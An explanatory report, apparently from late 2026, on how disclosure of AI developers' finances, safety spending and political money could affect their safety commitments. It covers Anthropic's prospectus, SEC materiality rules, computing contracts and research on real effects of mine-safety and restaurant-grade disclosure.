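# Disclosure of AI developers' finances, safety spending and political money

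## The question and the companies it concerns

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a few others. They publish statements of what they will do to keep those models safe. They also raise and spend very large sums. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, more than any company had raised in an earlier stock market debut (The Paypers, 2026). Some developers, or their executives and investors, give money to election campaigns.

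AI developers' safety statements are public, but their money is harder to follow. Some of these companies publish full accounts and others publish none. Outsiders can mostly only guess at what any of them spends on safety, and whether a political donation becomes public depends on the route it takes. A law could require developers to publish their accounts, safety spending and political giving. The question is whether their safety commitments would then become stronger, weaker or only differently worded.

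A commitment becomes stronger when the developer promises more or makes the same promise in terms an outsider can check, and weaker when the developer withdraws it or ties it to a condition that may never be met. But wording can change without any change in conduct. A company's lawyers could replace "we will" with "we aim to" in every document while its engineers worked as before, and a reader comparing the two versions would conclude that the commitment had weakened. A company could also promise more while doing the same work. Accounting researchers use the term "real effect" for a change in a company's actions, as distinct from its statements, that results from having to disclose. Changes in actions and changes in statements need separate evidence.

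### Disclosing, limiting, auditing

Large restaurant chains in the United States have to print calorie counts on their menus. This is a disclosure duty, because a chain may still sell a 2,000-calorie breakfast as long as it prints the number. The ban on artificial trans fats is a limit on conduct, since labeling the fat doesn't make it legal. A health inspection is an outside audit, in which someone independent of the owner checks whether the kitchen is in the state the owner claims.

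These rules fail in different ways. Disclosure works only if somebody reads the information, cares about it and can respond in a way the company would rather avoid. A limit works only if somebody enforces it and lawmakers know in advance which conduct to forbid. An audit needs a standard to check against. This is already a problem for safety spending, because no accounting standard defines it and two developers could honestly classify the same week of computer time differently.

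Public debate often confuses the three, especially when a regulator's name appears on a document. A US company that wants to sell shares to the public first files a prospectus, on Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has approved the shares or "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November 2026, which allowed Anthropic to sell its shares but implied no official view of whether they were a good investment or its models were safe. Such a filing discloses annual financial statements that independent accountants have audited, but the warnings and descriptions around them get no comparable check. Nothing in the process limits how much a company may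 lose.

The rules differ for the three things a developer might have to publish: finances, political money and safety spending. For finances, the law relies on disclosure and audit. For political money, it combines disclosure with limits. US law caps what a person may give to a candidate but does not cap gifts to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Standard accounts do not list safety spending separately, so an investor who wants the figure has to ask the developer for it.

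### What counts as a commitment

A published safety commitment is a developer's public statement of what it will or will not do to keep its AI systems safe. Many of these commitments are in the developer's safety framework, a document that sets out risk thresholds and the measures tied to them. Others appear in blog posts, executives' speeches and now prospectuses.

The companies' commitments vary a good deal in firmness. Anthropic has promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an AI commentator's close reading of the prospectus, concludes that the company will do this whatever its rivals do. The promise is firm because the presence or absence of the evaluators would show whether Anthropic had kept it. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a hedged aim from the same filing: "We cannot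 assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". That purpose is to develop advanced AI for the benefit of humanity, and it is hard to think of an event that would prove Anthropic in breach of this statement.

The hedge is weak evidence of bad faith, because buyers of shares can sue over misleading statements in a prospectus, so lawyers hedge nearly everything in it. How firm a safety commitment sounds also doesn't determine whether it is legally binding. A conditional commitment falls between a firm promise and a hedged aim. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will slow the development of its most advanced models only if the rest of the industry does too, so the value of that commitment depends on competitors Anthropic does not control.

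### What each company's legal form obliges it to publish

In the United States, whether a company must publish its accounts depends on how it raises money. Companies whose shares trade on an exchange must file quarterly reports and audited annual reports with the SEC, while private companies generally don't have to. Which AI developers must publish accounts therefore has little to do with how capable or dangerous their models are. Their status in December 2026 was as follows.

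| Developer | Legal form | Stock market status | Accounts open to the public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | US public benefit corporation | On Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Its own |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a US corporation | SpaceX on Nasdaq since 12 June 2026 | SpaceX's, with AI as one segment |
| Google | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a US corporation | Alphabet listed for many years | Alphabet's, for the whole group |
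| Meta | US corporation | Listed for many years | Meta's, for the whole group |
| OpenAI | US public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation | Private; listing expected in the first half of 2027 | None for the operating company; draft prospectus confidential |
| Mistral | French company | Private | No SEC filings |
| DeepSeek | Chinese company | Private | No SEC filings |

Anthropic is the simplest case because AI is its only business, so its accounts cover nothing else. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a public purpose stated in its charter. It priced its shares at $83 the day before trading began (Anthropic, 2026). The prospectus had become public 24 days before the first day of trading.

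SpaceX took about the same time to go from filing to listing. Elon Musk's rocket company bought xAI, his AI and social media company, in February 2026, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 20 May and listed on Nasdaq 23 days later. Until the filing, xAI's losses had been private. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX's AI division lost $2.47 billion on revenue of $818 million and accounted for 76 percent of the group's capital spending, according to The Korea Herald's *SpaceX IPO filing lays bare losses and Musk control*. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), which covers the quarter to 30 September, is one of the regular reports that a listed company must file.

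Even so, those reports do not include separate accounts for xAI. SpaceX reports AI as a segment named Super Intelligence, which covers models, applications, data centres and rented computing capacity, according to International Business Times UK's *SpaceX Rockets Past Estimates and Fuels AI Hype*. The segment's revenue reached $7.56 billion in the third quarter. Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026) reports that much of that was rent paid by other AI companies, including Anthropic and Alphabet, to use SpaceX's computers. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how xAI's own models are doing. Musk has also confirmed that committees of independent directors are considering a merger of SpaceX with his car company, Tesla. They have agreed no terms, but a merger would put xAI inside a still larger set of accounts.

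Google and Meta have been in that position all along. Both publish a great deal, but they use AI in their advertising, their consumer products and, at Google, its cloud business, so it is difficult to separate the cost of training a model from other costs. Much of US securities disclosure also depends on whether a fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding to buy, sell or vote. Because Alphabet is so much larger than Anthropic, a safety budget that would stand out in Anthropic's accounts could be too small to be material in Alphabet's.

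OpenAI has the most unusual structure. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, OpenAI Group PBC, and appoints its whole board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. When the company reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation held 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft roughly 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. On 8 June 2026, OpenAI announced in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had sent the SEC a draft prospectus, and added that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) notes that a confidential filing lets the regulator see the company's finances well before the public can. The company had meant to list its shares in 2026 and now expects to do so in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to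 First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Until then, the public learns about OpenAI's finances from leaks and from figures the company chooses to release. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) rests on a report in The Information, which relied on people familiar with the company's books. The Paypers reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, while Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), drawing on the Financial Times, gives the company's forecast of 2026 revenue as $35 billion. Both figures can be right, since annualised revenue multiplies a recent short period up to twelve months, and a fast-growing company always looks bigger on that measure. A company that publishes audited accounts also has to report the revenue it actually earned.

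Mistral and DeepSeek are subject to French and Chinese company law, respectively. A US disclosure duty that applied only to listed companies would not cover either of them, or OpenAI, which is not currently listed. Lawmakers could instead apply the duty to any developer that offers a model to American users, though this would be harder to enforce against a foreign developer that lets anyone download its models.

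### Who would use the information

Investors have the most obvious use for disclosure, since they can refuse to buy or demand a lower price. In early October 2026 prospective buyers thought Anthropic was worth up to $2 trillion. After the company briefed them on its finances later that month, they cut the estimate to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion, The Paypers reported. A sharp fall in technology shares lowered the estimate again, but not until November, so the briefing is a plausible cause of the first cut. One company's numbers can also affect another's fundraising. Exame puts OpenAI's operating loss in the latest quarter at about $13.5 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic, and investors have taken the gap as a reason not to value the two so similarly. OpenAI has since had to seek less money at a lower valuation. These examples all concern profit and loss, however, and the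 same investors might not react to a figure for safety spending.

Outside shareholders have much less leverage through their votes than through share prices. Anthropic has five classes of common stock and sold only one of them to the public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each of those Class A shares carries one vote. But a company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic elects the majority of the board. The Los Angeles Times column says public shareholders have "zero voice", which is nearly true in practice, although they do have votes. At SpaceX, Musk keeps 85.1 percent of the voting power. Large investors in a private company may also see its figures without any law requiring it, as OpenAI's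 prospective backers did, so a new duty to publish would help everyone else more.

Employees often know more about safety work than any report could contain. They can compare a published figure with what they see at work, and a false one is risky for the company because they can object, resign or join a competitor. At Anthropic they will also hold a class of stock with votes on certain limited matters, and Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees acting together could overrule the trust. However, the listing is likely to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, which gives them reasons not to publicise bad news.

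Customers can leave, and large ones can write conditions into their contracts. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (The New Republic, 2026) reports that two business customers bring in about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and that observers widely believe them to be SpaceX and Microsoft. If so, SpaceX is Anthropic's customer, rents computing capacity to it and, through xAI, competes with it. SpaceX would then have plenty of bargaining power but no straightforward interest in using it to promote safety. Individual subscribers can cancel, but this matters to a developer only when many do so at once.

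Voters cannot directly control a company, but they can elect legislators who will regulate it. They can also vote against a candidate whose backers they distrust, if they learn who the backers are before election day. Public opinion also affects companies through the stock market. Hürriyet Daily News reported that ahead of Anthropic's listing, some investors worried about growing public hostility to AI and about a regulatory crackdown by a Democratic-led Congress.

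Regulators depend least on publication, because they can often demand documents in private. The SEC has had OpenAI's draft prospectus since June, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware spent nearly a year in talks with OpenAI before it reorganised. How they can use the information depends on their mandates, and the SEC's disclosure rules exist mainly for investors. Chakravorti (2026) objects to this focus in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. He argues that Anthropic wrote at great length about the risks to shareholders but said little about the risks to everyone else, and he proposes a second prospectus for the public.

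## What financial disclosure rules require

Congress passed the two main US securities laws in 1933 and 1934, after the stock market crash of 1929. Officials in several states could already block the sale of shares they considered a bad investment. Congress instead let companies sell shares in almost anything, however risky, if they first described the investment to buyers in detail. The SEC created forms for these disclosures. Regulation S-K lists, in numbered items, what companies must describe in the forms, and Regulation S-X governs the financial statements.

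### The duties of a listed company

A company preparing to list its shares can send the SEC a draft registration statement for staff comment and keep it confidential until 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to investors. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its Form S-1. It published the form on 26 October (Anthropic, 2026) and set a price range on 10 November, exactly 15 days later, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). By the time the selling began, the SEC had had a draft for about five months.

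Four items of Regulation S-K matter most here. Item 101 requires a company to describe its business, including its competitors, its workforce and the effects of government regulation. Item 103 covers lawsuits, but a company may leave out a claim for damages if the sum at stake is no more than 10 percent of its current assets (cash and whatever it expects to turn into cash within a year). Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, The Tech Portal reports, so Item 103 by itself would not have required it to disclose a $13 billion damages claim.

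That exemption covers only disputes that are mainly about damages. Early in 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company had limited military use of its models, and Anthropic sued the Pentagon. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that one judge ruled for the company, another sided with the government in a narrower case, and both sides are appealing.

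Item 105 requires companies to disclose risk factors, which warn investors of things that could harm the company. If these run past 15 pages, as Anthropic's 93 pages do, the company must add a summary of no more than two pages. Companies don't have to give probabilities or amounts, so they can describe a remote danger and a likely one at similar length and in much the same tone.

Item 303 requires "management's discussion and analysis", in which executives explain the results and describe known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to change them. They also have to say what cash the company will need and where it will come from. This section is often the most useful part of a filing for outsiders, because executives have to explain the numbers as well as report them. A prospectus can also contain awkward estimates that a company would otherwise have little reason to publish.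 Anthropic estimated that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules, according to The Indian Express (2026). Enforcing those rules more strictly would therefore cost the company money.

After listing, a company files an annual report on Form 10-K, with audited statements, and a shorter report on Form 10-Q after each of the first three quarters. Accountants ordinarily review interim statements rather than audit them, which means they question management and look for unusual changes without testing the underlying records. Most of the figures that newspapers quoted from Anthropic's prospectus are interim. Anthropic's first annual report as a listed company, for 2026, is due by the end of March 2027.

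A company must report some events on Form 8-K within four business days, without waiting for its next regular report. The SEC's list of these events includes signing or ending a major contract, replacing the auditor, losing a chief executive and suffering a cyberattack that the company judges material. The theft of a developer's most valuable model could well trigger this duty. The list has no specific item for a dangerous safety test result or a rewritten safety framework.

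The SEC may let companies report less often. President Trump called in September 2025 for half-yearly reports in place of quarterly ones. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, backed the idea, and the agency has been working on a rule to let companies choose. Anthropic's results show what half-yearly reports would hide. Its quarterly figures imply an operating loss of about $1.67 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and show a profit of $974 million in the second. A half-yearly report would have given only the combined loss of $693 million, which looks like a business near break-even. Investors would not have seen the third-quarter loss of $567 million until the following year.

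Atkins also opened a review of Regulation S-K in January 2026, asking for comments on how to limit it more closely to what is material to investors. The SEC had already cut it back in 2020, when it stopped requiring companies to publish a table of their contractual obligations. That table would have helped show how much Anthropic had promised to spend on computing.

### What counts as material

Two Supreme Court cases define materiality. *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) concerned a proxy statement, the document a company sends its shareholders before a vote. TSC's management had asked shareholders to approve a sale to National Industries, which already owned about a third of TSC, and one shareholder complained that the document left out facts about National's influence over the company. The lower court had treated a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.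 The Supreme Court instead required "a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important". It also phrased this test as whether the missing fact would have significantly changed the "total mix" of information available. The Court worried that the lower standard would lead nervous managers to bury shareholders in trivia, and Anthropic's 93 pages suggest that this still happens to some extent under the stricter one.

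In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court set out how to judge whether an uncertain future event is material. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was. Shareholders who had sold before the merger sued. Basic argued that talks become material only when the two sides have agreed on a price and a structure. The Court rejected this and instead weighed the probability of an event against its magnitude, in light of everything else the company does. It also noted that silence is not misleading where there is no duty to disclose. A company can therefore keep a material fact private unless a rule requires its disclosure or omitting it would make another statement misleading.

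To see how the balancing works for an AI accident, suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that one of its models will cause an accident next year that costs the company $20 billion in damages and lost business. The expected loss is 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million. Judges don't literally do this multiplication, but it gives a sense of scale. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so $200 million is roughly 0.02 percent of its value, and its lawyers could reasonably argue about whether the risk was material. The same accident would ruin a developer worth $15 billion, so whether the risk was material would be much less open to argument.

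Now suppose the accident would also do $500 billion of harm to people outside the company, none of which it would have to pay for. The expected harm to those people is $5 billion, 25 times the company's own expected loss, but it adds nothing to the calculation. The victims might have no legal claim, or no way to prove which model hurt them. Even if they could sue, the company might run out of money, and its shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares.

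Harm to outsiders becomes material when it also hurts the company, for example through new regulation or a customer boycott. Disclosure therefore depends as much on liability law as on securities law. If a legislature made developers pay for the whole $500 billion, the risk would belong in the prospectus even if the disclosure rules didn't change.

### Anthropic's figures

In September 2026, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) noted that no public document yet contained audited figures for Anthropic's growth and margins. The prospectus provided several years of these figures seven weeks later. The table gives the main results in billions of dollars, with 2025 figures from Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) and 2026 figures from The Indian Express.

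| | Whole of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.3 |
| Computing and infrastructure costs | 7.33 | 8.95 |
| Operating loss | 8 | 0.693 |
| Accounting charge tied to fundraising | 34 | 72.4 |
| Net loss | 42 | 80.7 |

The net loss is mostly due to the rise in Anthropic's valuation. The company had raised money partly through convertible notes, which are loans that investors can swap for shares. If a $100 note converts into a fixed number of shares and those shares double in value, the note is now worth about $200 to its holder. Accounting rules then require the company to record a $100 loss, even though it has paid no cash. Anthropic's valuation rose steeply in the first half of 2026, and this charge rose with it to $72.4 billion. The rest of the net loss consists of the operating loss and about $7.7 billion of other non-operating items.

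The operating loss is therefore the best place to start in judging how the business itself is doing. Mowshowitz goes further and calls Anthropic profitable, because it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half. A company can have positive cash flow and still make an operating loss, since some costs, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash. But paying staff in shares dilutes the stakes of existing shareholders, which is a real cost to them, so "close to break-even" seems a fairer description of the half-year.

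Operating figures also need careful reading, because a non-cash charge can turn a profit into a loss. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*, a Reuters report on the amended filing of 2 November, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026), the operating loss for that quarter included a $2 billion non-cash charge for a donation-matching programme. Without it, Anthropic would have reported an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

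Computing is Anthropic's largest cost, and the prospectus only partly shows how it is used. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated that serving customers accounted for $2.38 billion of the $8.95 billion computing cost in the first half. Free access to Claude accounted for at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. Anthropic describes its computing as a single shared resource and doesn't explain how it divides that resource among these uses, so outsiders can estimate the research share but can't break it down further.

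### Adding up the computing contracts

Anthropic has also promised to buy a great deal of computing, and press reports of the total differ by hundreds of billions of dollars. The first public prospectus left the total blank, so journalists added up the contracts. Before these details became public, AllMind could count only about $180 billion from the company's announcements.

CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report of 29 September, drew on the confidential draft. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) attributes the figure of up to $807 billion to MarketWatch, while The Indian Express attributes it to The New York Times. Tom's Hardware lists contracts that add up to that figure. Comparing the contracts behind the two totals, in billions of dollars, explains the difference.

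| Contract | September draft | Prospectus of 26 October | Can Anthropic cancel? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broadcom, equipment leases | 161.2 | 161.2 | No, except on default |
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | No, except on Google's breach |
| Amazon | 110 | 110 | No, except on Amazon's breach |
| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | Only for breach or missed delivery |
| SpaceX | up to 84.5 | up to 120.5 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
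| AMD | over 20 | over 20 | No, but no fixed sum |
| Nscale | not counted | up to 44.6 | In limited cases |
| Lambda | not counted | 41.3 | Partly |
| Further Google-designed chips | not counted | 125–150 | Not stated |
| Total | 518 | 782–807 | |

About half of the gap between $518 billion and $807 billion comes from the last contract in the list, under which Anthropic estimates what it will pay for chips due between 2028 and 2031. Most of the rest comes from Nscale and Lambda, two suppliers absent from the earlier total, and from larger deals with SpaceX and Microsoft. The draft put the non-cancelable share at about 80 percent, which matches the combined share of the Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts.

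Other tallies use other subsets. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gets $637 billion by leaving out AMD and the later chips. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026) explains that Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) adds the later chips to $417 billion, Anthropic's figure for a group of agreements. UA.News says Anthropic signed those agreements by the end of 2025, while Bloomberg, as relayed by Hindustan Times, says it signed them after that. Bloomberg's version fits better, because at the end of 2025 Anthropic had only about $55 billion in purchase commitments and about $50 billion in leases that had not yet begun.

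The amended filing of 2 November gave the company's own total, $895.4 billion. This is more than any press tally, even though Hindustan Times notes that it leaves out AMD and the later chips because neither deal has a fixed dollar commitment. The comparable October figure is therefore Kahawatungu's $637 billion, which is more than $250 billion lower. Tom's Hardware had warned that the first version of the filing mentioned deals it didn't describe. One of these may be the $125.2 billion in lease payments that UA.News reports for data centres Anthropic is arranging for itself, though some of this may overlap with the Broadcom leases. Adding AMD and the later chips brings the company's total above $1 trillion.

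The timing of the payments matters more than their total for judging whether Anthropic can pay. The Standard reports that about $69.8 billion falls due in the year after 30 September, and about $447.5 billion before the end of 2030. The first amount roughly equals a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate, which is about $68 billion. Anthropic also has cash, but it has to pay staff and other suppliers too.

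If a law required developers to publish their "computing commitments" without defining the term, their disclosures would be as hard to compare as these tallies.

### Research spending and business segments

US accounting rules require companies to record most research and development spending as an expense in the year they incur it, and to disclose the total. Companies don't have to say what the research was for. For financial years beginning after 15 December 2026, a new standard will require listed companies to break down their expenses further in their annual reports, but by type of cost, such as pay and depreciation. The salaries of staff who test models for dangerous behaviour will still go into the same total as those of staff who make models more capable.

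Large companies also have to report results for separate segments of their business. A segment is a part of the company whose results the top executive regularly reviews when deciding where to put resources. The company must generally report a segment separately if it accounts for at least 10 percent of revenue, profit or assets. Two companies doing similar AI research can therefore report it quite differently if they are organised differently.

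Alphabet reports three segments, Google Services, Google Cloud and Other Bets (its experimental businesses). It puts the cost of developing its general AI models in a fourth category, "Alphabet-level activities", which also includes corporate overheads. Meta has two segments, one for Facebook, Instagram and its other apps, and one for virtual-reality headsets and related devices. Most of its AI work falls into the first. Both companies also publish their total research spending and explain large changes in it, but they don't give separate figures for Gemini or Meta's Muse models.

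SpaceX gives more detail because it has a separate AI segment. Its filings also disclosed a large Anthropic contract months before Anthropic had to publish anything itself. According to the investment site inter.capital, SpaceX's May 2026 prospectus disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for computing, up to $45 billion in all. By October the maximum had grown to $120.5 billion. Tom's Hardware puts the monthly payment at about $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers the full capacity, which it expects to do in December 2026. That would be $9.3 billion a quarter, more than the AI segment's total third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion. Unless SpaceX reports its rental income separately, the segment's results will become an even poorer guide to xAI's own models.

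### Organisations without listed shares

US law requires even a private company to register with the SEC and report regularly if it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with at least 2,000 holders, or at least 500 holders who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise. The limit used to be 500 holders of any kind, which was one reason Google went public in 2004.

Congress loosened the rule in 2012, and a large developer can now stay below the limit fairly easily. Employees who got their shares as pay generally don't count toward it. The law also counts only holders "of record", meaning the names on the company's register, so an investment fund with hundreds of clients usually counts as one holder. A private company that raises money often files a short notice on Form D, which lists the amount and the names of executives and directors but includes no financial statements.

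Most non-profits must file a yearly return, Form 990, with the tax authorities and show it to anyone who asks. It covers income, spending, assets, grants and the pay of senior staff. OpenAI was purely a non-profit when it filed for 2016, and the return showed that it had paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, more than $1.9 million. The form now reveals much less about OpenAI. The Foundation must report its own finances and list related organisations, but it doesn't have to include the accounts of the operating company, which develops the models and makes the losses. A non-profit can also file its return more than ten months after the year it covers, and a public charity may leave its donors' names off the public copy.

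In Britain, nearly every limited company, listed or not, must file annual accounts at a public registry, Companies House. Large companies must have their accounts audited and add a strategic report that describes their main risks. Small companies can file much less. France has a similar filing duty but lets smaller companies keep their accounts confidential.

Britain's public registry contains accounts from some research companies that US law would not require them to publish. DeepMind Technologies, the London company at the centre of Google's AI research, reported turnover of £826 million and a profit of about £44 million for 2020. But other Alphabet companies were paying DeepMind for its research, so Alphabet was in effect both buyer and seller, and the profit is weak evidence of whether the work would have made money on the open market. American developers' British subsidiaries also file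 accounts, but these cover only the subsidiary.

Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, also requires the board of a public benefit corporation to give shareholders a statement, at least every two years, on how the company has served its public purpose and the people its conduct materially affects. This is the only duty described here that directly requires a developer to report on how it serves people other than its investors. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of how well the company did. The directors can choose standards they expect to meet, and they don't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless the company's charter requires it.

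### The case for a second prospectus

Chakravorti argues that Anthropic's disclosures under that Delaware duty describe effort rather than results, and he wants the company to add a "Public Risk Statement". He and the charity Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 risks from AI, drawn from investigations, court cases and technical reports, that records who bore the harm. He compared the register with the prospectus and found that Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and does not mention the loss of human skills. In the statement, Anthropic would have to say who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

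Defenders of the present rules can argue that investor disclosure was never meant to inform anyone else. Chakravorti partly concedes this by tracing the prospectus to the railway manias of the nineteenth century, when it was used to warn investors. A court applying *TSC* would ask what a reasonable shareholder wants to know, and it has no obvious way to consider the interests of, for example, a content moderator in Kenya.

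This answer describes materiality correctly, but lawmakers have previously required companies to report more than material information. In 2010 Congress made listed companies report on mine safety, and on whether minerals in their products had helped to finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The European Union has gone further with sustainability reporting rules based on "double materiality", under which a company must report both what could hurt its finances and how it affects people and the environment. EU lawmakers have since reduced the number of companies the rules cover, partly because of complaints about cost.

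The harder problem for Chakravorti is attributing harms to a particular company. His examples include a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud-detection algorithm, a Polish doctor whose skills declined after relying on AI, and a Kenyan worker who had to label toxic text. The source he cites for the Dutch case dates from 2021, the year Anthropic was founded, and the source for the Kenyan case concerns work done for OpenAI. These are harms from AI in general, and Anthropic couldn't sensibly put a figure on its share of them. A company could report on incidents involving its own models, or on misuse it detected, and an outsider could check the report against other evidence.

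Chakravorti also argues that shareholders will eventually bear many of these costs. Where he is right, existing rules may already require disclosure, and the company's lawyers have judged the risk too small or too remote to report. A new document would add most where the costs never reach shareholders, but in those cases its supporters would need a justification other than protecting investors.

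## Does public accounting change what companies do?

Chakravorti's second prospectus would achieve little if AI developers published it and carried on as before. Economists and accounting researchers have studied for decades whether disclosure rules change conduct, mostly looking at rules on pollution, workplace safety and pay. The more careful studies tend to find changes of around 10 percent in the direction lawmakers wanted. But some rules have driven companies away or discouraged investment, and others have improved the reported figures without clearly improving conduct.

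### The chain from publication to conduct

*Full Disclosure* (2007), by the policy researchers Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, describes disclosure as a chain of events. A company publishes information, and someone who cares about it notices and responds in a way that hurts the company's finances or reputation. The company then changes its conduct to avoid that harm. A company that expects such a response may change before anyone complains.

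In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display the letter grade from their hygiene inspections in the window. A diner who sees a C can go to the restaurant next door, and losing customers gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen. This works only if diners see the grade and have somewhere else to eat. Few diners would look up grades in a filing cabinet at the county offices, and even a well-informed diner will put up with a C if the next restaurant is 40 miles away.

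The last link causes the most trouble, because a restaurant owner who wants a better grade can get one without cleaning the kitchen. In the best-known study of the scheme, published in 2003, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspectors became more likely to award scores just above the cut-off for a higher grade once they knew that customers would see the grade.

### Separating a rule's effect from everything else

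Comparing conduct before and after a rule doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because other things change at the same time. Suppose a new rule makes listed companies publish their mines' safety records, and serious injuries at those mines fall from 10 to 7 per thousand workers. Over the same years, injuries at privately owned mines, which the rule doesn't cover, fall from 10 to 8. Better equipment might explain a drop of 2 at both kinds of mine. The extra drop of 1 at the listed companies' mines is the estimated effect of the rule.

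Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the rule. Researchers cannot observe this, so they check whether the groups moved together in earlier years and look for other events that might have affected only one of them.

The Los Angeles restaurant grades show how much depends on this assumption. Jin and Leslie compared the county with the rest of California and concluded that grading had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent. For years this was a standard example of successful disclosure. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalysed the data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before grading began. Illness then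 fell in Los Angeles, but it also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, so the earlier study had mistaken the end of the outbreak for an effect of grading.

### Mine safety records in financial reports

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Senator Jay Rockefeller responded by adding a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that Congress passed that summer. Listed companies that own US mines must now include serious safety citations, proposed fines, legal actions and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. They must include the citations even if they are immaterial. If an inspector orders miners out of an area because of imminent danger, the company must also report the order on Form 8-K.

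Almost none of this information was new. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, had published its records online since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But the records were hard to connect to the companies that investors owned. Someone who looked up the Jim Bridger coal mine in Wyoming would have found the name Bridger Coal Company. Two thirds of that company belonged to PacifiCorp, which belonged to an energy company owned by Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway. After 2010, Berkshire Hathaway listed the mine's citations in its own annual report.

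The law mainly changed where the records appeared, so *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) could test whether location matters. The study compared mines owned by 151 companies that had to report with mines whose owners did not file with the SEC. Its citation data covered 2002 to 2013, with about 2,700 mines in the first group and 23,500 in the second.

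After the rule took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent at the reporting companies' mines relative to other companies' mines, and injuries fell by about 13 percent. The researchers counted only injuries that killed or permanently disabled a miner or kept one off work for at least a week, because minor injuries are easier to hide. The reporting companies' mines averaged 1.45 such injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, so the fall is roughly one fewer serious injury a year for every 500 workers.

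Lenient inspectors do not seem to have caused the drop in citations by classifying serious violations as minor ones. They could have spared companies embarrassment this way, because only serious violations had to appear in the filings, but minor citations would then have risen, and they fell too. The researchers also found no sign that listed companies were selling their most dangerous mines to private owners more often.

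Public anger is harder to exclude as an explanation, because it produced the law and listed companies may be more sensitive to it. But listed and private owners responded about equally to an earlier episode in 2006. Two accidents in West Virginia killed 14 miners that January, newspapers gave mine safety a burst of coverage, and Congress passed a law that applied to all mines. The owners' similar response makes anger alone a less likely cause of the gap after 2010, although one episode can't rule it out.

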